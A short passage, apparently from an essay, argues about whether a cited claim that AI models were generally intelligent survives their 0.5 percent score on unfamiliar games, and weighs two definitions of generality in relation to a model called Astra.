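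The history of the scores is also a problem for Chen and colleagues. They called models generally intelligent in February, but in March the best score from that generation of models was 0.5 percent, on games that people can solve without instructions. If generality requires learning unfamiliar tasks about as well as a person does, this is strong evidence that those models lacked it, though that particular objection no longer applies to Astra. If generality requires only competence at a wide range of familiar tasks, the low score showed one more gap in the models' uneven abilities, and the existence of AGI did not depend on Astra's success.
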